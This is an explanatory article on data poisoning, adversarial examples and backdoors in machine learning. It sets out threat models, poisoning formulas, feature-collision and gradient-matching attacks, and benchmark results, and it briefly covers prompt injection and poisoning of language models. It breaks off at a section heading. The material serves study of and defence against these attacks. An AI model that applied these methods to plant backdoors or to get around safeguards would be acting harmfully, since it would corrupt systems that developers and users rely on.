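# Data poisoning and adversarial examples in machine learning, and why no general fix is known

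## Attacks on training data and attacks on inputs

Data poisoning and adversarial examples are two ways to make a machine-learning model go wrong without breaking into the computer that runs it. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes some of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained model gives a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person. The network labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly.

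Both kinds of attack belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field on one preprint server from 2021 to July 2024. Researchers still have no general fix. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

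### How a model learns

A model is a function. It takes an input $x$, which may be an image stored as a grid of numbers or a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next token. What the function does depends on its weights $\theta$, adjustable numbers of which a large language model has billions. Training is the search for good weights. The trainer collects $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, and chooses a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the desired one. The aim is to make the average loss small:

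$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, because using the whole set would take too much computation. After many steps the trainer stops, fixes the weights and puts the model to use.

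A poisoner changes some of the training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, which changes the weights $\theta$ that training produces. The maker of an adversarial example leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the input $x$ given to the trained model. Both attackers can use gradients. For an adversarial example, the attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel of the input and changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss. Poisoning takes more computation because the weights depend on the poison. To judge a candidate sample, the attacker has to work out how training on it would change the weights, which puts one optimisation problem inside another.

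Developers train a language model in several stages, on different data. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its developers first trained it on good answers to sample requests (supervised fine-tuning). They then had people compare answers, and trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust InstructGPT's weights so that its answers would receive a higher reward. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

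An attacker can poison either the plentiful, low-quality text used for pretraining or the scarce, carefully made data used for post-training. The pretraining text includes web pages, which anyone can publish, and the answers and comparisons used in post-training often come from many human contributors whom the developer does not know well. Companies that build on a finished model may also fine-tune it on their own data, which an attacker could poison too.

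### Threat models

Judging whether a model is secure requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals using categories borrowed from computer security. An attack on availability makes a system useless to everybody, for instance by lowering its accuracy on all kinds of input. An attack on integrity produces particular wrong outputs that suit the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative models they add misuse, where the attacker gets past the developer's built-in restrictions.

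An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything, including the model's weights, to black-box, where they can at most send queries and see the answers. Most real cases fall in between. Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some can insert training samples and choose their labels. Some can insert samples but must leave the labelling to somebody else, so the labels look correct to a human checker (clean-label poisoning). Others can change only the inputs of a finished model. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so it requires control of both training data and later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other kind of attack on predictive models that needs both.

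A well-stated threat model lets readers see how much a result depends on its assumptions. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest margin they can find. Their attacker wants to raise the error rate as far as possible, knows the learning algorithm and the whole training set, and can add a sample with a false label. They concede that knowing the training set is generally unrealistic, but argue that the assumption gives the worst case and that a real attacker could collect similar data from the same source and practise on that. The first argument is sound, but the second needs its own evidence, since poison tuned on substitute data may do less damage to the real model.

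Attackers can also be less sophisticated than expected. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it, using cropping, masking and blurring without computing a gradient. Security researchers use the broad term "evasion" for any input changed to escape a classifier, while "adversarial example", in its strict sense, covers only changes within a stated limit.

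### Poison count and poisoning rate

An attack's poison count is the number of poisoned samples in the training set, and its poisoning rate is their share of the set. Biggio and colleagues added one poisoned sample to a training set of 100 images of handwritten digits, for a count of 1 and a rate of about 1%. In the runs they show, that sample raised the classifier's error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These are chosen examples on a very small training set, and when they repeated the attack with more poisoned samples, the results varied a good deal from run to run.

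The amount of data an attacker needs varies more widely for spam filters. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, passed on the abstract of a study in which Nelson and colleagues made that filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Mason added that he had not seen spammers do this. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, needed far more. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one random string of letters. The filter estimated how typical a word was of spam by dividing its occurrences by a total, so every extra message enlarged the total and made real spam words look less suspicious. After 341,700 such messages, a hundred for each of the 3,417 genuine spam messages in the test, 101 of the genuine ones got through. The attack worked only because the filter retrained itself on everything it received,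 which *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also lists as one of the openings for poisoning.

A poisoning rate for text is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of documents or of tokens. Suppose a corpus holds a million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, including 1,000 poisoned documents of 200 tokens each. The poisoning rate is then 0.1% by documents and 0.02% by tokens.

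As training sets grow, it matters more whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. An attack that had to poison 0.1% of that text would need 11 billion tokens, which few attackers could place. The size of the corpus gives no protection against an attack that needs only a fixed number of examples.

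### Telling the attacks apart

Several other things resemble data poisoning or adversarial examples, and a defence against one of them often does nothing against the rest.

| | What changes | When | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Samples in the training set | Before or during training | Training carries the change into them |
| Adversarial example | One input, slightly | In use | None |
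| Label noise | Labels, by mistake | While people or programs label the data | Training carries the mistakes into them |
| Tampering with weights | The weights, or updates to them | During or after training | Direct |
| Prompt injection | Text in the model's input, which contains instructions | In use | None |

Label noise can look like poisoning to someone who inspects the data. A 7 labelled "1" is the same sample whether an annotator mislabelled it by accident or an attacker did it deliberately. But an attacker chooses samples for the damage they do. Biggio and colleagues started their attack from a random sample with a flipped label, equivalent to one ordinary labelling mistake, and then adjusted the image step by step to maximize the damage. The final sample did significantly more harm than the random flip.

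Deliberate changes to inputs also do far more damage than random ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared random noise with changes computed to cause errors in classifying images of digits. When noise made the digits hard for a person to read, about half were still classified correctly. Computed changes roughly one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. A model's performance on natural errors is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an attacker, who looks for the worst case.

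Tampering with a model's weights, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning, can create the same backdoor as poisoned data. It happens when a supplier provides a doctored model, or in federated learning, where many participants train on their own machines and send updates to a central server. Inspecting the training data doesn't help, because the data may be clean.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and outside material through the same channel. An attacker hides an instruction in an email or a web page, the text enters the model's input, and the model may follow it. Like an adversarial example, prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged. The usual difference is that a hidden instruction works through its meaning and can be any length, whereas an adversarial example depends on a small change that preserves the input's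 meaning. Attackers also use gradients to search for strings of text that push a language model past its restrictions, and these strings share features with both kinds of attack.

### Borderline cases

An artist can add a faint pattern to her pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on them learns something false. Researchers at the University of Chicago released a tool for this, Nightshade, in 2023. She is an attacker in the threat model, even though she owns the pictures and has broken into nothing, because the term describes her role and not whether she is in the right. This becomes data poisoning if a developer collects the pictures and trains on them, and until then it is only an attempt. If she instead intended the same pattern to make an already trained model misread the picture when someone feeds it in, the picture would be an adversarial example.

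Many chatbots look up documents and place them in the model's input next to the question. If a chatbot retrieves a false web page this way, and no developer ever trains on it, the page is not data poisoning because it never affects the weights. It is prompt injection if it contains instructions to the model. If it contains only false statements, it is neither, and the model is relying on a bad source. A practical test is to remove the page from everything the chatbot can retrieve. This ends a retrieval problem, but poison that has gone through training stays in the weights. The same page can become poison later if a developer's next collection of web text includes it.

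The last case is an image with a change too small to notice, placed in a training set under its correct label. It looks like an adversarial example, and the attacker may have computed it in much the same way, but it is clean-label data poisoning because it takes effect through training. The input that the model later gets wrong can be a different, unaltered image. Defenders also put slightly altered images into training sets. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit classifier and brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with only a standard penalty on large weights. Because this is nearly the same operation as the attacker's, the definition of data poisoning has to include the purpose of the change, which a defender may be unable to tell from the altered image alone.

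### Origins

Most of the early work concerned spam filters. At a conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a filter named POPFile. The first added random words to spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second used hidden images that reported back when a message had arrived, and after 10,000 messages to a single user it yielded a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. He called both attacks poisoning, but by the definitions above they were attacks on inputs, because he altered the messages the filter had to classify and not its training data. Vassilev and colleagues date the first real poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and the poisoning of spam classifiers to 2008. Earlier poisoning studies had dealt only with simple anomaly detectors when Biggio and colleagues showed in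 2012 that an attacker could compute harmful training samples for support vector machines, a standard and widely used type of classifier. A year later, Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" while studying deep networks, the many-layered models that had recently become dominant in image recognition. For every image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. Other networks, including ones trained on entirely different data, also misclassified some of the altered images, so an accident of one training run could not explain the errors. Between pairs of digit classifiers, the rate at which this happened ranged from 2% to 87%.

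## Poisoning without a trigger

In some poisoning attacks, the attacker changes only the training data and never alters the inputs to the finished model. The attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy, which is called indiscriminate poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong output on chosen inputs, perhaps a single photograph, and prefers the model to work normally on everything else so that nobody becomes suspicious.

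### A problem with two levels

Write $D$ for the clean training data, $P$ for the poison, and $L(D\cup P,\theta)$ for the average loss on both together. The victim trains in the ordinary way and ends up with weights that make this loss small. The attacker picks $P$ in the knowledge that the victim will do so:

$$\max_{P}\;A\big(\theta^*(P)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}L(D\cup P,\theta)$$

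The inner problem, on the right, is just training. The function $A$ is the outer objective, which measures how well the trained weights suit the attacker. For indiscriminate poisoning, $A$ is the average loss on a set $V$ of clean inputs that the attacker holds back for the purpose. For targeted poisoning, it depends on a single target input $x^t$ and the false label $y^{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker wants for it:

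$$A_{\text{indiscriminate}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\qquad\qquad A_{\text{targeted}}(\theta)=-\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^t),y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The minus sign appears because the attacker wants the loss for the false label to be low. The two attacks can otherwise be identical. Both usually limit the number of poisoned samples and, if the poison has to be clean-label, how far each image may depart from an ordinary one.

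Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. They also tested a simpler attack, in which the attacker maximises the same training loss that the victim minimises. It was ineffective against neural networks, and the accuracy of one network rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. A high loss on the training data, poison included, does not imply a high loss on clean inputs, so the attacker needs a separate outer objective.

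### A case to solve by hand

Estimating an average is one of the simplest learning problems. The model has one weight $\theta$, and the mean of the data is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $(x-\theta)^2$. Suppose the clean data are 1,000 values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, and the attacker wants to raise the estimate.

If the attacker may add ten values and each must lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is ten values of 1. The mean becomes $510/1010\approx 0.505$, a shift of about 0.005. Without the restriction on size, a single added value $v$ moves the mean by $(v-0.5)/1001$. A value of 10,000 moves it by about 10, and the attacker can move it as far as they like by choosing a larger $v$.

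The median hardly changes. With 1,001 values, it is the 501st smallest, however large the largest is. If the clean values are evenly spread, the median moves by about 0.0005, whether $v$ is 2 or a billion. This is because the median minimises the average of $|x-\theta|$, and the gradient of $|x-\theta|$ has the same size however far $x$ is from $\theta$, while the gradient of the squared loss, which the mean minimises, grows with that distance.

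Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move an estimate without limit. If $T$ is the estimate, $n$ the number of clean values and $m$ the number of added ones, then

$$\varepsilon^*=\min_m\left\{\frac{m}{n+m}\;:\;\sup_{|P|=m}\big|T(D\cup P)-T(D)\big|=\infty\right\}$$

Adding one value to 1,000 clean ones is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/1001$ here and approaches zero as the data set grows. If an attacker adds 999 enormous values, the median is still no higher than the largest clean value. Adding a thousandth lets the attacker move the median arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is one half.

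A high breakdown point protects against unlimited damage but doesn't necessarily prevent small shifts. Adding ten values of 1 to evenly spread data moves the median by 0.005, as much as it moves the mean. Pixel values are also bounded, so an attack on an image classifier is closer to this case, but a poisoned image can still lie far from the clean ones because it has many pixels. One family of defences builds on estimators with a high breakdown point.

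### From support vector machines to deep networks

For larger models, the attacker can start from some poisoned sample and improve it by gradient steps. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial P}=\frac{\partial A}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P}$$

The first factor is easy to compute. The second describes how the trained weights would change if the poison changed a little, and nearly all the difficulty lies there. At a minimum of the training loss the gradient is zero, and it must stay zero as the poison moves. Differentiating that condition gives

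$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta P}L$$

Biggio and colleagues used this idea against support vector machines. Only the training samples on the edge of the margin enter the equations, so with 100 samples the system is small. They moved the poisoned image by a small fixed step, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until the loss on 500 held-out images stopped rising. With a linear classifier they also had to limit how far the image could move, because the error surface has no upper bound, much as with the mean. The changes to the images make some visual sense. A 7 labelled as a 1 developed a straighter lower stroke and looked more like a 1, and a 9 labelled as an 8 grew rounder at the bottom.

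The same calculation is impractical for a deep network. The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for ten million weights it has $10^{14}$ entries. A deep network's loss also has no single minimum. Training from another random start, or with the data in another order, gives different weights, and poison that works for one set of weights may not work for another. In principle, the attacker could avoid the matrix by differentiating through every training step, but Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable for deep networks in *Witches' Brew*. An approximation called MetaPoison differentiates through only two training steps and averages over 24 models. They calculated that using it to make one set of poison for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, takes about as much computation as 8,900 passes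 through the training data.

All the attacks below on deep networks are therefore approximations. When one fails, the network may be hard to poison, or the attacker may have missed more effective poisoned data.

### Lowering accuracy overall

The crudest indiscriminate attack is label flipping, in which the attacker gives some samples false labels but leaves the samples themselves unchanged. The attacker can pick the labels to flip randomly or deliberately. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that raise a support vector machine's error the most. Flipping labels requires no knowledge of the model, but someone who checks the labels can spot it.

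Lu and colleagues compared label flipping with more elaborate attacks under the same conditions. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added poisoned images equal to 3% of the number of clean ones. Their own attack solves the two-level problem approximately. It avoids building the large matrix by using a standard numerical method that needs only the product of that matrix with a vector. A second network produces the poisoned images, so the attacker doesn't have to adjust them one at a time. It takes clean images with their labels and alters the images slightly, leaving the labels unchanged, and the attacker trains it to raise the victim's loss on held-out data. The amount of computation therefore stays the same however many poisoned images the attacker wants.

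| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Drop from label flipping | Drop from back-gradient attack | Drop from the attack of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | too costly to run | 4.29 |
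| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | too costly to run | 5.54 |

The drops are in percentage points. Logistic regression is a simple linear classifier. Convolutional networks are the usual design for images, and ResNet-18 is one with 18 layers. The back-gradient attack is an earlier method that estimates the effect of the poison from a limited number of training steps.

Label flipping barely affected the networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many flipped samples as there were clean ones, the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. The back-gradient attack had looked strong in its original tests on 1,000 training images, but on the full data it was weak and took about 2,150 hours against the convolutional network. Both this attack and the one by Biggio and colleagues weakened when Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set and kept the poisoning rate at 3%. These results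 suggest that the dramatic early result with a single poisoned sample depended partly on its tiny training set and linear classifier.

Deep networks are robust to indiscriminate poisoning attacks that take little compute. But the best attack in the table does more damage to ResNet-18 than to logistic regression, though on different data, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the network they used to generate poison was too limited to find the strongest attacks. They wanted an accuracy drop much larger than the poisoning rate, as attackers achieve in simpler settings, but did not get one. Overall damage grows with the poisoning rate both in these classifiers and in language models, for which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan fitted a power law in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (2026).

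The attack's effect also depends on what the attacker knows. Biggio and colleagues had argued that an attacker could prepare poison using substitute data, and Lu and colleagues tested a related assumption by making poison for one model and using it on another. Poison made against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the other two MNIST models by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. Poison made against the convolutional network transferred well, lowering the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than poison made against logistic regression itself. Among these three models, an attacker who has to guess the victim's model seems to do better by making poison against a complex one.

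### Unlearnable examples

The attacks so far add a little poison to a large clean set. A person who wants to stop others from training on their photographs is in a different position, because they can alter every picture before they release it. Researchers call the results unlearnable examples. In the two-level problem, the clean data $D$ disappears from the inner line and the victim trains on altered samples only:

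$$\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

Each change $\delta_i$ must be small enough to keep the picture useful to people. The outer objective is still a high loss on clean inputs.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, added what they call error-minimizing noise to training images, which lowers the training loss. Gradient descent adjusts a network to reduce its errors, so if the noise already makes an image easy to classify, the network can rely on the noise and learn little about the face or animal in the image. Clean photographs do not contain the noise, so the trained network does badly on them. The noise worked whether each image had its own pattern or all the images of a class shared one, and Huang and colleagues also tried it on face recognition.

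In 2021, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues used adversarial examples as the poison. For example, an attacker can compute a small change to a picture of a dog that makes an existing network classify it as a cat, and keep the label "dog". A new network trained on many such pictures will learn to associate the patterns of cats with the label "dog", and will misclassify clean pictures of cats. Every label looks correct to a person, but the data affects the network much as mislabelled data would.

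Both methods depend on how the victim trains. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training breaks the protection of error-minimizing noise. Adversarial training alters each image to raise the loss, which undoes the effect of noise meant to lower it. The paper proposes noise designed to keep the loss low even after such alterations. This helps against adversarial training, but whoever collects a released photograph can try new training methods on it for years. Lu and colleagues note that critics have accused this line of work of giving people a false sense of security. The network can also learn from unaltered pictures of the same kind if the trainer has plenty of them.

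### Feature collision

Targeted poisoning is easy when the attacker controls the labels, because they can add the target image to the training set with the wrong label and the network will memorise it. It is harder in clean-label poisoning, where the attacker can't control the labels.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited the gap between how an image looks and how a network represents it. The layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those features. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of $x$ just before the last layer. The attacker takes the target $t$, say a fish, and an ordinary base image $b$ from the class the target should end up in, say a dog, and computes the poison

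$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term moves the poison's features onto those of the fish, and the second keeps the poison looking like the dog, so a person labels it "dog". When the victim trains on it, the boundary has to shift so that the poison falls on the dog side. The fish has almost the same features, so it tends to fall on that side too, even though the attacker never alters its photograph.

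Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on transfer learning, a common practice in which a developer takes a network that someone else has trained and retrains only the last layer for a new task. They retrained the last layer of a large image network on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, so the victim would see nothing unusual.

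Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training samples, so it could fit every sample exactly, including the poison. The attacker also knew the frozen network, which is plausible when a developer builds on a public model.

However, a single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, using an airplane as the target and a frog as the base. The last layer's decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed so that they grouped the poisoned frog with the other frogs again, while the airplane stayed with the airplanes. In effect, the poison had relied on a flaw in how those layers processed images, and training on a correctly labelled example of the flaw repaired it.

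To get around this, the attack used 50 poisons made from many different base images, with a faint copy of the target blended into each at 30% opacity. The network could no longer separate the target from all of the poisons, so it put the target in their class. This succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the target was an airplane and the poisons were frogs, it succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified least confidently. Fifty images are about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. However, it is debatable whether an image containing a faint copy of another still counts as clean-label. The victim's network also started from trained weights rather than from scratch.

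### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would still work on a model trained from scratch. They describe a security system that classifies luggage, and an attacker who wants a particular bag to pass as safe. Adding a photograph of the bag with the label "safe" would work, because each training step would include the gradient of that mislabelled photograph. The attacker can't do this if people check the labels, but can alter other, correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the mislabelled photograph's.

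The attacker chooses images that really belong to the class $y^{\text{adv}}$ and finds small changes $\Delta_i$ that minimise

$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\ell\big(f_\theta(x^t),y^{\text{adv}}\big),\;\sum_i\nabla_\theta\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big)\Big)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. To see why this might work, write $g$ for the gradient on the training data and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss of the target under its false label. One training step of size $\eta$ changes that loss by roughly

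$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta g)-\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\approx-\eta\; g\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

If the angle between the two gradients is below 90 degrees, a small enough training step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, the gradient of $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ goes to zero.

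The theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. A zero gradient means that training has reached a flat point of $\ell_{\text{adv}}$, but the target may not get the false label there. The theorem also requires alignment at all the weights that training passes through, while the attacker computes the poison at one fixed set of weights. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training of a ResNet-18 and found that its average stayed positive in every pass through the poisoned data but turned negative without poison.

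The practical advantage of this attack is that it takes less computation. The attacker needs one trained network and works only with the poisoned images, so they don't have to know the rest of the training set. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the images by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they altered 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels and succeeded 80% of the time. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while they estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

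Developers routinely shift, crop and mirror training images at random, a practice called data augmentation, and this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Geiping and colleagues raised it back to 91.25% by applying the same random changes while they computed the poison. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a commercial Google service that trains models on customers' data, using a larger limit of 32 levels. The service ranked the false label first in one run out of five and among its top five labels in every run.

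### The same attacks under common conditions

These success rates are hard to compare because they come from different networks, data sets and limits on the poison. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran several attacks in one framework. They first tested the attacks under conditions similar to those of the original experiments, and feature collision succeeded 92% of the time. Convex polytope, a related attack that places several poisons around the target in feature space, succeeded 88% of the time.

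Then Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one condition at a time. With ordinary data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. When the victim used a different network from the one the attacker had practised on, both rates fell below 20%. Success also depended heavily on the choice of classes, and the original papers had mostly tested one or two favourable pairs, such as frogs and airplanes. Some of the clean-label poisons were visibly altered, including an image of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

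Finally, they set up a benchmark with random targets, a limit of 8 brightness levels on the change to each pixel, and 100 trials for most tests. In the transfer tests, the victim retrained only the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The tests that trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 used 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and bullseye polytope is a later variant of convex polytope. The figures are success rates in percent.

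| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unseen networks | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, known network | TinyImageNet, last layer, unseen networks | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
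| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |

In the transfer setting, most of the threat depends on the attacker knowing the frozen network. Against unseen networks, no attack succeeded much more than 10% of the time. When the victim trained from scratch, gradient matching was the only attack that worked on both data sets, but its 26% success rate was far below the 90% reported in its own paper. The tighter limit on pixel changes and the mix of victim networks each explain part of the gap. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark, they got 45% against ResNet-18, the design they had used to prepare the attack, and 8% against an older design called VGG11. Preparing the attack on six networks, two of each design in the test, raised the VGG11 figure to 35%, so the success rate falls much less when the attacker can cover the likely designs in advance.

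The two sets of benchmark results roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, because Tom Goldstein is an author of the feature collision paper, the gradient matching paper and the benchmark. The work dates from 2018 to 2020 and concerns image classifiers much smaller than current models, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. The finding that results are sensitive to small changes in set-up is more useful for judging new claims about poisoning.

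### From one input to a group

Schwarzschild and colleagues also flipped the target image horizontally before showing it to the poisoned model. Feature collision then succeeded only 7% of the time. This is a serious problem for an attacker in the physical world, where a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Somebody who wants a traffic camera to miss blue Toyota sedans has to poison the model for a group of images of those cars.

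Researchers call this a subpopulation attack. The outer objective becomes an average over a group $G$:

$$A_{\text{group}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

If $G$ contains one image, this is the targeted attack described earlier, and as $G$ grows, the attack becomes more like indiscriminate poisoning. The attack can still escape notice when $G$ is fairly small. If $G$ makes up 1% of all inputs, a model that gets every member wrong loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy, although a developer who measures accuracy on $G$ separately will see the failure. The same objective describes an attacker who wants a language model to repeat a false medical claim however the user words the question.

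Nightshade, the tool for artists, applies a similar idea to image generators. These models learn from captioned pictures, and the attack targets every request that contains a certain word. To make requests for a dog produce cats, the tool takes a picture of a dog with an accurate caption and changes it slightly so that its features resemble those of a cat. A person still sees a dog with the right caption, but a generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats. This is essentially feature collision with a caption in place of the label. It needs no trigger because it works on ordinary requests that the attacker has not altered.

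A large training set offers less protection here than one might expect, because the poison is diluted mainly by other pictures of the same thing. Suppose a set has a billion captioned pictures, of which 100,000 mention a particular breed of dog. An attacker who adds 1,000 poisoned pictures of that breed has poisoned 0.0001% of the whole set but about 1% of the pictures that teach the model the word. Common subjects are therefore harder to attack, and a single artist with a few dozen pictures would need others to choose the same word and the same false meaning. The artist also has to guess how the developer's model will represent images, and a poor guess is likely to weaken the attack, as with feature collision on unseen networks.

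## Backdoors planted through training data

A backdoor has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is an input pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign or a name in a sentence, and the payload is the behaviour it activates. In targeted poisoning, the attacker has to choose the victim inputs before training, but with a backdoor they can choose later, because any input containing the trigger will work.

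### Three measurements

Write $f$ for the poisoned model, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, $T'(x)$ for the same input with a similar but different trigger, and $y^*$ for the label the attacker wants. A claim to have planted a backdoor needs three numbers:

$$\Pr\big[f(T(x))=y^*\mid y\neq y^*\big]\qquad\quad \Pr\big[f(x)=y\big]\qquad\quad \Pr\big[f(T'(x))=y^*\mid y\neq y^*\big]$$

The first is the attack success rate, which excludes inputs that truly belong to $y^*$ because they would count as successes without any attack. The second is ordinary accuracy, which should match that of a model trained the same way on clean data. The third tests whether the model has learned this particular trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) call it the success rate with a wrong key and argue that it should be 0%.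 If a face recognition system lets in anyone who wears glasses, its owner will soon notice, and people who don't know about the attack can use the flaw.

It also helps to show the trigger to a clean model, because a sticker can lower any classifier's accuracy. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested this with a yellow square on traffic signs. The square lowered a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and a network trained to mislabel signs with the square scored 1.3% on them. About eight points of the drop can therefore be explained by the square alone, without a backdoor.

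The attack success rate can be hard to define for language models, since the attacker may want the model to produce an insult or a political slant. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses a function that scores each output from 0 to 1 for the behaviour the attacker wants. The success rate is the average score, so it depends on how good the scoring function is.

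### Why ordinary test scores miss a backdoor

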